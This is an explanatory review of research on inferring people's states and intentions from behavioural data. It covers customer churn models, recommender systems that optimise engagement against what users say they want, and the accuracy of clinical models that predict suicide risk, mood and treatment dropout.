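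Marketing researchers have a family of models for this problem, of which the best known is the Pareto/NBD model, named after two probability distributions. It assumes that each customer buys at random moments, at her own average rate, until she leaves for good at some moment that the shop never sees. Both the buying rate and the chance of leaving differ between customers. If we knew both for a particular customer, the chance that she is still a customer would be:

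1 / (1 + (μ / (λ + μ)) × (e^((λ + μ)t) − 1))

Here λ is her monthly purchase rate while she is a customer, μ is her monthly rate of leaving, and t is the number of months since her last purchase. The analyst has to estimate both rates from the records of all customers.

Two hypothetical people, Ann and Beth, have each bought nothing for three months, and both have a leaving rate of 0.05 per month. Ann used to buy about once a month (λ = 1), so the formula gives a 48% chance that she is still a customer. Beth used to buy about twice a year (λ ≈ 0.17), so her chance is 83%. Ann's chance is lower because a three-month gap is unusual at the rate she used to buy but normal at Beth's.

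A simple rule ignores this difference and might treat every customer as lost after three months without a purchase, or after six. When marketing academics compared the rules that firms typically use with models that account for it, the rules did at least as well at telling active customers from inactive ones and at picking out the best future customers. The models were better only at forecasting the customer base's total purchases.

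*A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* later came to a more favourable conclusion. It found that the models beat simple rules at predicting how many purchases a customer would make, whether she would make any, and whether she would be among the top customers, but that they couldn't predict when she would next buy well enough for practical use.

The two comparisons give different answers on which method better identifies active customers and future top customers. This may be because the model's advantage depends on how much customers differ from one another. If everybody bought at Ann's rate and had the same chance of leaving, the model and the rule would rank customers identically, because only the time since the last purchase would vary. A manager who knows the trade could then pick a sensible cut-off without statistics. If some customers buy like Ann and others like Beth,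 a single cut-off will be wrong for one group or the other.

Either method is hard to check because the usual test is whether the customer buys again within some period. If the shop watches for three months, there is a 61% chance that Beth will buy nothing even if she remains a customer, in which case a method that correctly said she was still a customer would be marked wrong.

Silence also may not reflect a decision. Someone who cancels a membership has decided to leave, but someone who stops opening a shop's emails may never have thought about leaving. In *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye*, Ascarza, Netzer and Hardie (2018) studied a daily-deal website and a performing arts organisation where some customers left openly and others silently, and modelled the two groups separately. Only customers who leave openly give an analyst a record of something close to an intention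 to leave.

### Whom can an offer keep?

Firms usually want to know which customers are about to leave so that they can offer them a discount or some other reason to stay. This assumes that the customers most likely to leave are also the ones an offer is most likely to keep, but Eva Ascarza found in field experiments that they were not the same people.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter.

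| Risk of leaving | Leave without an offer | Leave with an offer | Customers kept per 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 58% | 20 |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | 100 |
| Low | 5% | 6% | −10 |

If a model sorted customers into these groups perfectly, the firm would send its offers to customers in the top row, where they do a fifth as much good as in the middle row. Many high-risk customers may have already decided to leave, and people tend to stop reconsidering a plan once they have settled on it. So the better a model detects a settled intention to leave, the more offers may go to people who will leave anyway. In the bottom row, the offer does slight harm, perhaps because it reminds people that they are paying for something they rarely use.

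To find the customers in the middle row, a firm has to send the offer to some customers at random, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group leave. It can then model how much difference the offer makes for each kind of customer, and send it where that difference is largest. Records of who left in the past aren't enough on their own, because they don't show what the same customers would have done if the firm had treated them differently.

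## Do recommender systems infer what users want or only what they click?

Whenever someone opens an app, a recommender system chooses which products, songs or posts to show. Most recommenders learn from behaviour such as clicks, likes and viewing time, and researchers usually test them on how well they predict further clicks. A good score doesn't show whether they have inferred what people want. Some recommenders try to infer a person's goal for the current visit, which is close to an intention, but ranking a social media feed depends more on preferences.

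### Intents learned from clicks

Someone might open a music app in the morning to find something to play while she works, and in the evening to discover new bands. Her listening history is nearly the same at both times, but different songs would suit her. Intent-aware recommenders try to account for this difference in purpose. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2024) reviewed 85 papers and found that researchers rarely define "intent". Some use it to mean a goal, while others mean little more than an interest in certain products.

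Some systems use a short list of intents that designers write, such as "find background music" and "discover new music". A model estimates which one applies, and the system can adjust its recommendations to match. The company can check the model's guesses by asking a sample of users what they came for.

Much of the research instead uses latent intents, which have no names. An ordinary recommender may give every user and every item a list of numbers, and score an item by how well its list matches the user's. DGCF, a model from 2020, cuts each list into chunks and treats each chunk as a separate intent. Suppose there are two chunks, and a user's numbers match a tent's at 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, for a total of 1.0. A cookery book that matches at 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.7, so the system would show her the tent first. Training adjusts the numbers so that items people clicked on tend to score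 higher than those they didn't. Another part of the model pushes the chunks to carry different information.

Nobody labels the chunks. One might correspond to shopping for presents, another to living somewhere cold, and a third to nothing recognisable. Training keeps whatever helps predict clicks, and Jannach and Zanker warn that latent intents may have no strong connection with users' real intents. The usual test can't detect this problem. Researchers hide some of each user's clicks and check whether the model recommends the hidden items, which it could do well without identifying any of the user's intents.

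### Five intent models against older methods

Latent intents might still be useful if they improved predictions. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested this in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*. They started with 88 papers and kept the 13 that were recent, had appeared in leading journals or conferences, and proposed a model that produces a ranked list of recommendations. They asked for code where it was missing, but could get only five of the 13 models running with reasonable effort.

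They compared each of the five intent models with traditional methods that don't model intents, after trying 35 to 50 combinations of settings for each traditional method. All five intent models were less accurate than at least one traditional method. The results for an intent model called DCCF are typical. It was tested on data from Gowalla, a service where people recorded the places they visited. The scores measure recall, here the share of the places hidden from the model that appear among a user's top 20 recommendations.

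| Dataset | DCCF, as originally reported | DCCF, run again | RP3β, a traditional method | Same popular places for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.245 | 0.025 |

RP3β takes short walks through the data, from a user to a place she visited, then to someone else who visited that place, and then to another place that person visited. It recommends the places where these walks most often end, with an adjustment for popularity. It found about 30% more of the hidden places than DCCF did.

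The second run confirmed DCCF's original score, but the comparison with 12 other methods was flawed. The original researchers had fixed some important settings of those methods instead of tuning them. A new model can seem like an improvement if the methods it is compared with have poor settings.

The code for KGIN, another of the five models, produced a recall on a dataset from the music service Last.fm that was more than twice as high as its paper had reported. Shehzad and colleagues found that the test data overlapped with the training data for 17,290 of the 23,566 users. A model can score well on such users by memorising the training data. After the researchers merged the two sets, removed the duplicates and split the data again, several traditional methods beat KGIN. On a fashion dataset, KGIN took about 33 hours to train and was less accurate than a decades-old method that needed under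 three minutes.

One of the intent models, IDS4NR, did have an advantage. It is designed to separate a user's own interests from their tendency to follow the crowd, and on film ratings it recommended a much wider range of films than the traditional methods did, though with lower recall. Shehzad and colleagues judged that the wider range did not justify the loss of accuracy. But in their own results, IDS4NR came out ahead on this dataset in the combined score for accuracy, range and novelty.

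The study tested only five models and used their published settings, so more tuning might improve them. It also left out systems with named intents. Most importantly, all the tests used old data. If a model recommends a book a user would have loved but never saw, the test counts that as a mistake. An intent model could therefore predict hidden clicks less accurately and still be better for users.

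Live tests are more favourable to systems that use intents. Jannach and Zanker cite a field test at an online shop, where purchase rates rose markedly when the system switched strategy according to the shopper's assumed intent. They also cite a Spotify study which found that a user's intent affects which actions indicate satisfaction. For example, someone looking for new bands may happily skip a dozen songs, but someone who wanted background music would find that annoying. Both studies used named intents, though, so they don't support the claim that a model can discover intents from clicks.

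Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives the most detailed figures from a company. Meta asked random viewers of Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. It then checked its existing rules for inferring interests against the answers. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches the rules identified. Meta's figures imply that about 39% of all the videos in the survey were matches, so the rules were only somewhat better than picking videos at random. Labelling every video "not a match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules, which were right 59.5% of the time.

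Meta then trained a model on the survey answers, which raised the figure from 48.3% to 63.2%. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement (likes, shares and so on) by 5.2%. The new model relied largely on the main system's predictions of each viewer's behaviour. The behavioural data therefore contained information about people's interests that the old rules had missed, but Meta needed the survey answers to find it.

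### One click history, two selves

Behaviour can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love chips, or she may have been hoping that someone would take them away.

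Their model splits a user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and gets something out of the first few videos. After each video there is a probability *q* that she would still benefit from another. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest video, and with probability *p* it carries on to the next one whatever the reflective self would prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The average number of videos per visit is:

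1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term counts the videos she benefits from, and the second counts those she watches only because she didn't stop. Let *v* be the average value of a video while she still benefits, and *W* the value of whatever else she could have done in that time. Her average net benefit from a visit is then:

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Suppose that *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1, and that the platform tries two changes to its feed. The numbers are invented.

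| | Original feed | Feed that stays valuable for longer | More moreish feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that another video would benefit her (*q*) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Chance that she carries on by impulse (*p*) | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Average videos per visit | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Net benefit to her | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Both changes raise viewing from five videos to seven, so they look equally good to a platform that measures only how long people stay. But one makes her better off, while the other takes away most of the benefit she was getting. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, her visits will lengthen to 7.5 videos, when she will gain nothing from them. If it goes any further, she will stop opening the app. The platform would then lose its most engaged user without warning, as sometimes happens when people quit social media "cold turkey".

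Moreish content isn't always bad in this model. A feed can become harder to put down because its videos have become better, and then viewing and benefit may rise together for a while. But the platform can't tell from the length of a user's visits whether the user is benefiting more.

The model is theoretical, and it assumes that a person's reflective preferences are her real ones. Someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos and regrets it on Monday arguably wanted both to watch them and to spend the evening differently, and her later view may not deserve more weight. But a platform that learned only from her clicks could not take her regret into account at all.

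### What people say about the posts they see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, provides evidence on whether the two selves differ much in practice. The researchers studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the person, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

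People rated the tweets that Twitter had picked only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. If ratings followed bell curves, a random tweet from Twitter's selection would be rated higher than a random recent tweet about 52% of the time. For political tweets, Twitter's picks were rated 0.18 standard deviations lower, which corresponds to about 45% of the time. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that its ranking made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did, so time spent suggested a preference for the ranked feed that people's ratings barely showed.

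The ranking also picked tweets that expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had said they most wanted, out of roughly 20. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed built on what people say they want may therefore suit them better but show them less of what their opponents think.

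The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The third feed could also draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. With more tweets to choose from, people might have asked for polite ones from the other side.

In a later study of the same platform, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at people's values, which are broader than preferences about posts. They asked 715 American users how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model judged which of these values each post expressed. The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated with their own at 0.30 on average, but the values that X's ranking favoured among those posts correlated with their own at −0.15.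 The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and slight for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain this. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), presumably because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If it treats angry replies as signs of interest, it will show people more posts that anger them. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the data on likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people. If it is right, part of the problem is which behaviour X counts, and X could infer more about what people want by giving more weight to likes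 and less to argumentative replies.

### Does coming back show what people want?

Surveys about posts have faults beyond the general errors in stated intentions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. Participants said that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently, and that it is hard to get answers other than four or five on five-point scales. Platforms can ask only a few people about a few posts, so they have to predict the rest of the answers. On one platform, these predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation.

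Defenders of behavioural data can also point out that someone who regrets her evenings on an app is free to stop opening it. Return visits may therefore reveal considered preferences, even if clicks reveal only impulses. In a 2023 preprint of the Twitter study, Milli and colleagues describe a recommender that Agarwal and colleagues built on this idea, which uses when people return to judge whether its recommendations suited them. Ranking by engagement does well when measured by return visits. Several platforms told the workshop that users they had kept on roughly chronological feeds for months or years came back less.

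The model with two selves partly supports this argument, because its reflective self decides whether to visit. But in the example above, the user would visit both the feed worth 3.5 to her and the one worth 0.5. The platform can infer from her return that she expects to gain something, but not how much. Return visits would be more informative if the value of her other plans varied from day to day, since she would then skip the poorer feed more often.

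The length of a test also seems to matter. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer corrections for quality, such as those against clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active than others, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and continued to rise. A test of the usual one or two weeks could have led both companies to the wrong decision.

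In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked separate samples of about 60,000 to 75,000 users one of three questions about a video they had just been shown. They then tested whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day, beyond what past behaviour already predicted.

| Information used | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
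| Behaviour and background only | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Plus "How likely are you to return to view more posts like this?" | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Plus "Does this video match your interests?" | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Asking people whether they meant to return improved predictions of next-day visits, especially for users with little recorded activity, but asking whether the video had been worth their time did not. If people came back because they judged their viewing worthwhile, we would expect the second answer to help. This is mild evidence against treating next-day visits as a record of considered preferences. One video is a small part of a day's viewing, so a person's overall opinion of the app could strongly affect whether she returns without showing up in her answer about a single clip.

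Bakhshi and colleagues also built a model that predicts users' answers to the question about returning, and used it to rank videos in a 14-day live test. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, barely more than the margin of error, while clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6% and reports of objectionable content fell by 1.4%. Measuring only return visits would have missed most of this improvement.

Return visits may also be habitual. Someone who opens an app whenever she waits for a lift may not have decided to open it, just as a commuter who has resolved to cycle may board her usual bus out of habit. The argument from return visits holds only if users reflect and decide each time they return.

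Even settings that people can change deliberately are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. We can't tell from these choices what share of people want like counts hidden, which could be between those two figures or outside them.

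## How accurately can models infer patients' states and intentions?

A clinic might want to infer whether a patient intends to end their life or plans to stop a treatment. Most researchers have modelled later acts, such as self-harm, or related states, such as depression, stress, motivation and suicidal thoughts, which someone can have without intending to act on them. They have seldom checked a model against what patients intended.

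### Predicting suicide and self-harm

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The models mostly used health records, insurance claims and national registries, so the behavioural traces were events such as diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital visits. The ground truth was an act, either death by suicide or self-harm that led to hospital treatment.

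In the table, sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the models flagged, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the models did not flag.

| Outcome and type of study | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
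| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

The highest AUC and sensitivity come from case-control studies, in which researchers start with people who have harmed themselves and pick a comparison group who haven't. Telling these groups apart can be much easier than identifying which of a clinic's patients will harm themselves, and self-harm is also more common in the study sample than in the clinic. For example, Spittal and colleagues include a Turkish study by Cansel that compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. The patients made up 45% of the sample, and 84% of the people the model flagged were patients. At the 2.1% base rate of self-harm in the cohort studies, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about only 12% or so of the people it flagged.

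Cohort studies include a whole group of patients, whatever happens to them later, so they more closely resemble what a clinic faces. In these studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Even these results may be too favourable, since Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

#### What a flag means at different base rates

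A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by the model's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate. If a model flags 50% of people with the outcome and 5% of people without it, a flag multiplies the odds by 10. The pooled models performed about this well.

About 2% of people die by suicide in the year after they leave hospital following treatment for self-harm. A model's flag multiplies their odds of suicide by ten, from 2:98 to 20:98, which is a probability of 17%. In the general population, where the yearly rate is about 1 in 10,000, a flag from an equally accurate model raises the probability to about 0.1%. About five in six flags are false alarms in the first group, and about 999 in 1,000 are in the second.

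The same flag is correct more often when the outcome is more common. About 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm harm themselves again within a year, and 66% of flags for this outcome would be correct. But a hospital deciding whom to watch closely needs a forecast for the next few days or weeks, and fewer people harm themselves in that time than in a year. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks, so the share of correct flags would fall from 41% to 18%.

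A patient without a flag isn't much safer than average, either. In the cohort studies of suicide, 0.7% of all patients died by suicide, and the pooled figures imply a risk of about 0.4% for patients without a flag.

#### Telling suicidal intent from other self-injury

These models predict acts, and people who harm themselves don't always intend to die. A 2017 study in the review, by Walsh, came closer to testing intention. It used health records to separate patients who had attempted suicide from patients whose injuries were accidental, non-suicidal or of unclear intent. The model flagged 98% of the first group but also 42% of the second. Not being flagged was therefore strong evidence that a patient had not attempted suicide, while being flagged multiplied the odds of an attempt by only 2.3.

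### Surveys and sensors for suicidal thoughts

Health records change slowly, whereas suicidal thoughts can come and go within a day. Czyz, King and colleagues therefore followed 102 people aged 18 to 25 for eight weeks after a visit to an emergency department (*Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing*, 2023). Participants answered four short phone surveys a day about their mood, worries and suicidal thoughts, and wore a wristband that recorded their heart rate, steps and sleep. The researchers built models on data from some participants and used them to predict whether others would report suicidal thoughts the next day.

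The AUC was 0.84 with the surveys and 0.56 with the wristband. Adding the wristband data to the surveys left the AUC at 0.84. The surveys did better partly because they included direct questions about suicidal thoughts, but without those answers the AUC was still 0.76.

Participants reported suicidal thoughts on a third of all days, so false alarms are a much smaller problem here than in predicting suicide. But the AUC compares days from different people as well as from the same person, so some of the accuracy may come from identifying who often has suicidal thoughts. This is less useful to a clinician than knowing when a particular patient is getting worse.

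Other studies also found that surveys predict suicidal thoughts fairly well, but their results for sensors are mixed. *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research*, a review of 12 studies, gives AUCs of 0.74 to 0.86 for models that use repeated surveys. In one of those studies, by Horowitz and colleagues, adding sensor data to daily mood ratings lowered the AUC from 0.736 to 0.699. Extra data can make predictions worse when a model learns chance patterns that don't recur. *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* describes a study in which Kleiman and colleagues measured arousal through the skin in 25 psychiatric inpatients. Adding this measure to patients' reports of their feelings improved seven of eight models of how severe suicidal thoughts were, but worsened seven of eight models of whether patients had them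 at all.

*One-Week Suicide Risk Prediction Using Real-Time Smartphone Monitoring* reports the most favourable result for sensors. The study used changes in each patient's usual pattern of phone data to predict a suicidal or mental health crisis in the following week, with an AUC of 0.78. A crisis may disrupt someone's routine more than a suicidal thought does, which would make it easier to detect from phone data.

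### What sensors detect about mood and motivation

In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested whether phones and watches can detect how people feel at a given moment. They gave Apple Watches to people with depression and asked them 15 questions about their feelings, five times a day, during three eight-day periods. They then trained models on data from 195 of these people and tested them on another 50. For those 50, the models had only sensor data, such as heart rate, movement, noise and sleep, and no survey answers.

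The models beat chance on 12 of the 15 questions, but not by much. The table gives some of the results.

| What the person reported | AUC | Reliably better than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling energetic | 0.586 | Yes |
| Feeling sad | 0.573 | Yes |
| Feeling motivated | 0.567 | Yes |
| Looking forward to an activity | 0.551 | Yes |
| Putting effort into planning something | 0.520 | No |
| Feeling lonely | 0.516 | No |
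| Feeling happy | 0.508 | No |

Across the 12 questions, the AUC ranged from 0.537 to 0.586. Given one moment when someone felt any motivation and another when someone felt none, the model would rank the first higher only about 57% of the time. The sensors didn't reliably detect planning, which is the closest of the 12 questions to an intention.

The scores were low partly because the models had to separate "not at all" from every other answer, including "slightly". When the researchers kept only the moments in which people said they were "not at all" or "extremely" sad, the AUC rose to 0.71. So sensors may detect severe sadness better than these averages suggest, though a service would also have to deal with the moments in between.

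The models may also have relied on differences between people. Many gave a lot of weight to the watch's estimate of the energy a person burns at rest, which differs between men and women. Akre-Bhide and colleagues point out that the models may have been learning the wearer's sex. If men and women answer a question differently, a model could beat chance without detecting any change in how a person feels.

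Models usually do better when they can learn from some of a person's own answers. Akre-Bhide and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which models predicted mood with 78.7% accuracy when they had such data and 59.4% when they did not. Accuracy also dropped in new groups of people in larger tests, including the GLOBEM benchmark for depression and a study of schizophrenia trials.

#### One person, one year

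If people differ this much, it makes sense to build a separate model for each person. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*. Adults with recurrent depression wore a smartwatch and rated two core symptoms every evening for up to a year. The ratings added up to a score from 0 to 20. Of the 15 participants, 11 provided enough data. Each model learned from at least 60 days of data and then predicted the scores for up to the next 30 days.

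The researchers compared each model with a simple forecast, the person's own average score during the learning period. This is the right comparison because a clinic with enough ratings to build the model already knows that average, so the sensors are only worth using if they make the forecast more accurate.

Results can be misleading without this comparison. Suppose that one patient's scores alternate between 3 and 5, and another's between 13 and 15. A model that always predicts 4 for the first patient and 14 for the second is off by only one point each time, and it accounts for 96% of the variation in all the scores. But it can't distinguish either patient's good days from their bad ones, which is what a clinic would want from daily monitoring.

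Linear models were more accurate than the personal average for eight of the 11 participants. Random forests were also more accurate for eight, seven of whom were the same people. For two participants, both methods were slightly less accurate than the average.

The improvements were mostly small. The linear models reduced the typical error by between 0.05 and 1.23 points on the 20-point scale, and by less than a quarter of a point for six of the eight people. Before the study, the researchers set a target of explaining at least 30% of the variation in a person's scores with an average error below one point, but no participant's model met both conditions.

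Some of the improvement may not come from the sensors, because the models also used the date. If someone recovers gradually over a year, their average from the early months becomes a poor forecast, and a model could beat it just by extending the trend. An average of the person's last seven ratings would be harder to beat and would show more clearly what the sensors add.

Earlier studies reported more impressive figures. Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction*, found nine studies that had tracked people with depression for at least 12 weeks, four of which reported accuracies of 81% to 91%. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate it would have been to always predict each person's usual state. Passive-sensing studies also rarely check their models on outside data; Morgado (2026), in *Artificial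 intelligence in psychiatry*, cites a review in which only 2% had done so.

### Who is about to stop treatment?

Patients who stop a treatment leave a record of missed doses, uncollected prescriptions or unopened apps. Researchers often analyse these records with latent-state models because such models allow for a generally engaged patient missing a day. *Uncovering Social States in Healthy and Clinical Populations Using Digital Phenotyping* also notes that hidden Markov models can handle missing data, which is common in phone records.

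*A latent class approach to assess the effects of dynamic adherence* (2023) used such a model on six months of data about three kinds of heart-failure drug. Its researchers chose four levels of adherence, partly because the model fitted well and partly because they could interpret all four. Adherence describes what patients do, so we can't tell from a low level whether a patient has decided to stop, can't afford the drugs or keeps forgetting to take them.

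The modeller's assumptions can also determine what the states mean. *Recruitment and Ongoing Engagement in a UK Smartphone Study* examined how people kept reporting their symptoms for research on weather and pain, using a hidden Markov model with three states: high engagement, low engagement and disengaged. The researchers assumed that everyone started out highly engaged and that nobody who became disengaged could return. If someone stopped for a month and then came back, the model would have to class the gap as low engagement, even if they had decided to quit and later changed their mind.

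Patients also may not take the drugs they buy. *Prediction of long-term adherence to direct oral anti-coagulants* used a simpler Markov model, without hidden states, to predict how much of the time patients would have enough of a blood-thinning drug. It assumed that people took what they bought, so a patient who collected every prescription but took none of the drug would count as fully adherent. The model was fairly weak at identifying patients with intermediate adherence, who may be the ones a reminder would help most.

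#### Recovered, worse or just bored?

Dropping out of a digital treatment is so common that it is easy to predict. *Understanding What Drives Long-term Engagement in Digital Mental Health Interventions* cites a finding that only 3.3% of people in the general population were still using a mental health app after 30 days. A model that predicted that everyone would stop within a month would be right about 97% of the time. Unlike suicide, which is hard to predict because it is rare, dropout is the usual outcome, and the difficulty is identifying the few people who will stay.

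It is also hard to know why someone stopped. Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues (2019), in *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior*, use the term "e-attainment" for cases where people stop using a mental health programme because they have achieved what they wanted from it. Other people may stop because they are getting worse. *State-Dependent Missingness in Hidden Markov Models* gives the example of patients who react badly to a drug and leave a trial, which makes the drug look better than it is. A recovered patient and a deteriorating one could have identical records up to the day they stopped, although a clinic should phone only the one who is deteriorating.

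A service can also cause the disengagement it is trying to predict. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models each patient's engagement as a changing state, defined as their capacity to follow recommendations. Every recommendation can lower this capacity by adding to the patient's burden. Following one can lower it further through fatigue, or raise it by giving the patient confidence. If a patient skips two days of exercises and the app responds with more reminders, the reminders could make the patient less likely to exercise on the third day. Choosing the recommendation that works best today may therefore lead to worse results over the month.

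None of these states is a plan to stop treatment. A patient can lose the capacity to follow recommendations and still intend to follow them. Studies that compare inferred plans to stop treatment with patients' stated plans are hard to find, so there is little basis for judging how accurate such inferences are.

### Does help work better when a model picks the moment?

Inferring a patient's state is useful partly because the same advice may help at one time and not at another. Fowler, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose a hidden Markov model for people with bipolar disorder in *Individual causal effect estimation accounting for latent disease state modification*. The model estimates separately how an activity affects them when they are depressed, manic or neither. Just-in-time adaptive interventions try to apply this idea by sending support when someone seems to need it.

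Many of these services don't infer the person's state from behaviour. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a review of 62 just-in-time interventions for health-related behaviour, found that 55% relied only on what people reported about themselves and only 13 interventions relied solely on passively collected data.

A fair test compares help at moments chosen by a model with the same help at random moments. *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) reports two such trials, with 60 and 50 people, most of them healthy students. A chest sensor measured heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under stress. The system sent prompts when variability had been unusually low for 13 of the past 28 minutes, after allowing for movement, and also at random times. After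 each prompt, participants did a one-minute exercise, such as breathing slowly or focusing on an object.

People felt slightly less stressed after the exercises, regardless of the timing. In the first trial, average stress fell from 2.23 to 2.11 on a five-point scale, and ruminative thoughts fell by a similar amount. Heart-rate variability rose more after the sensor-triggered prompts, but these came when variability was unusually low, so it would probably have risen somewhat anyway. To measure the effect of the exercise, the researchers would also need to detect some of these drops without sending a prompt.

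*Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* reviewed five interventions. In studies with a control group, people who received these interventions improved more than people who received no treatment, but not significantly more than people who received an intervention without adaptive timing. There were too few studies to rule out a modest benefit from timing, but the evidence so far suggests that most of the benefit comes from the help itself.

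#### A trial of suicide-risk alerts

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested alerts in neurology clinics that didn't routinely ask patients about suicide. A model used each patient's health record to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days, and flagged 596 of 7,732 visits. The researchers randomly assigned each flagged visit either a pop-up alert or an icon that clinicians could easily overlook. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the icon.

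This is good evidence that pop-ups change what clinicians do. But the model had flagged everyone in both groups, so the trial doesn't show whether its choice of patients mattered. The trial also couldn't show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts, because the researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the next 30 days.

The model gave the 561 patients an average risk of about 3.3%, so if it had been well calibrated for these clinics, about 19 of them would have attempted suicide within the month. No attempts were recorded. The pop-ups can't explain this, because clinicians assessed very few of the patients in the icon group, and that group had no recorded attempts either. The clinics' records may have missed attempts treated elsewhere, but the model probably overestimated the risk considerably.

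### Is a weak flag worth acting on?

The best argument for these models is that they can direct limited attention to patients at much higher risk than average. Spittal and colleagues describe a study by Simon of visits to mental health specialists, in which the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days. A service that could phone only one patient in 20 would reach about 5% of the people who would otherwise die by suicide if it chose at random, and almost half if it used the model.

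Producing the flags also takes little extra work. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran a model on the records of 77,973 patients as they came in for care, without needing extra interviews or data. They judged the number of patients a clinic would need to screen reasonable, but the model's performance varied between settings, and they recommended recalibrating it before using it in a new one.

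Yet only about 0.3% of the flags in Simon's study, or roughly one in 300, were followed by a suicide within 90 days. Asking 300 people a few questions to reach that one may be worthwhile, but admitting all 300 to hospital would not be. Even the questions take time, and *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* notes that the extra work depends on where a clinic sets the threshold, how it handles repeated alerts and how many of the flagged patients its clinicians already know to be at risk. A lower threshold would catch more people but produce more false alarms.

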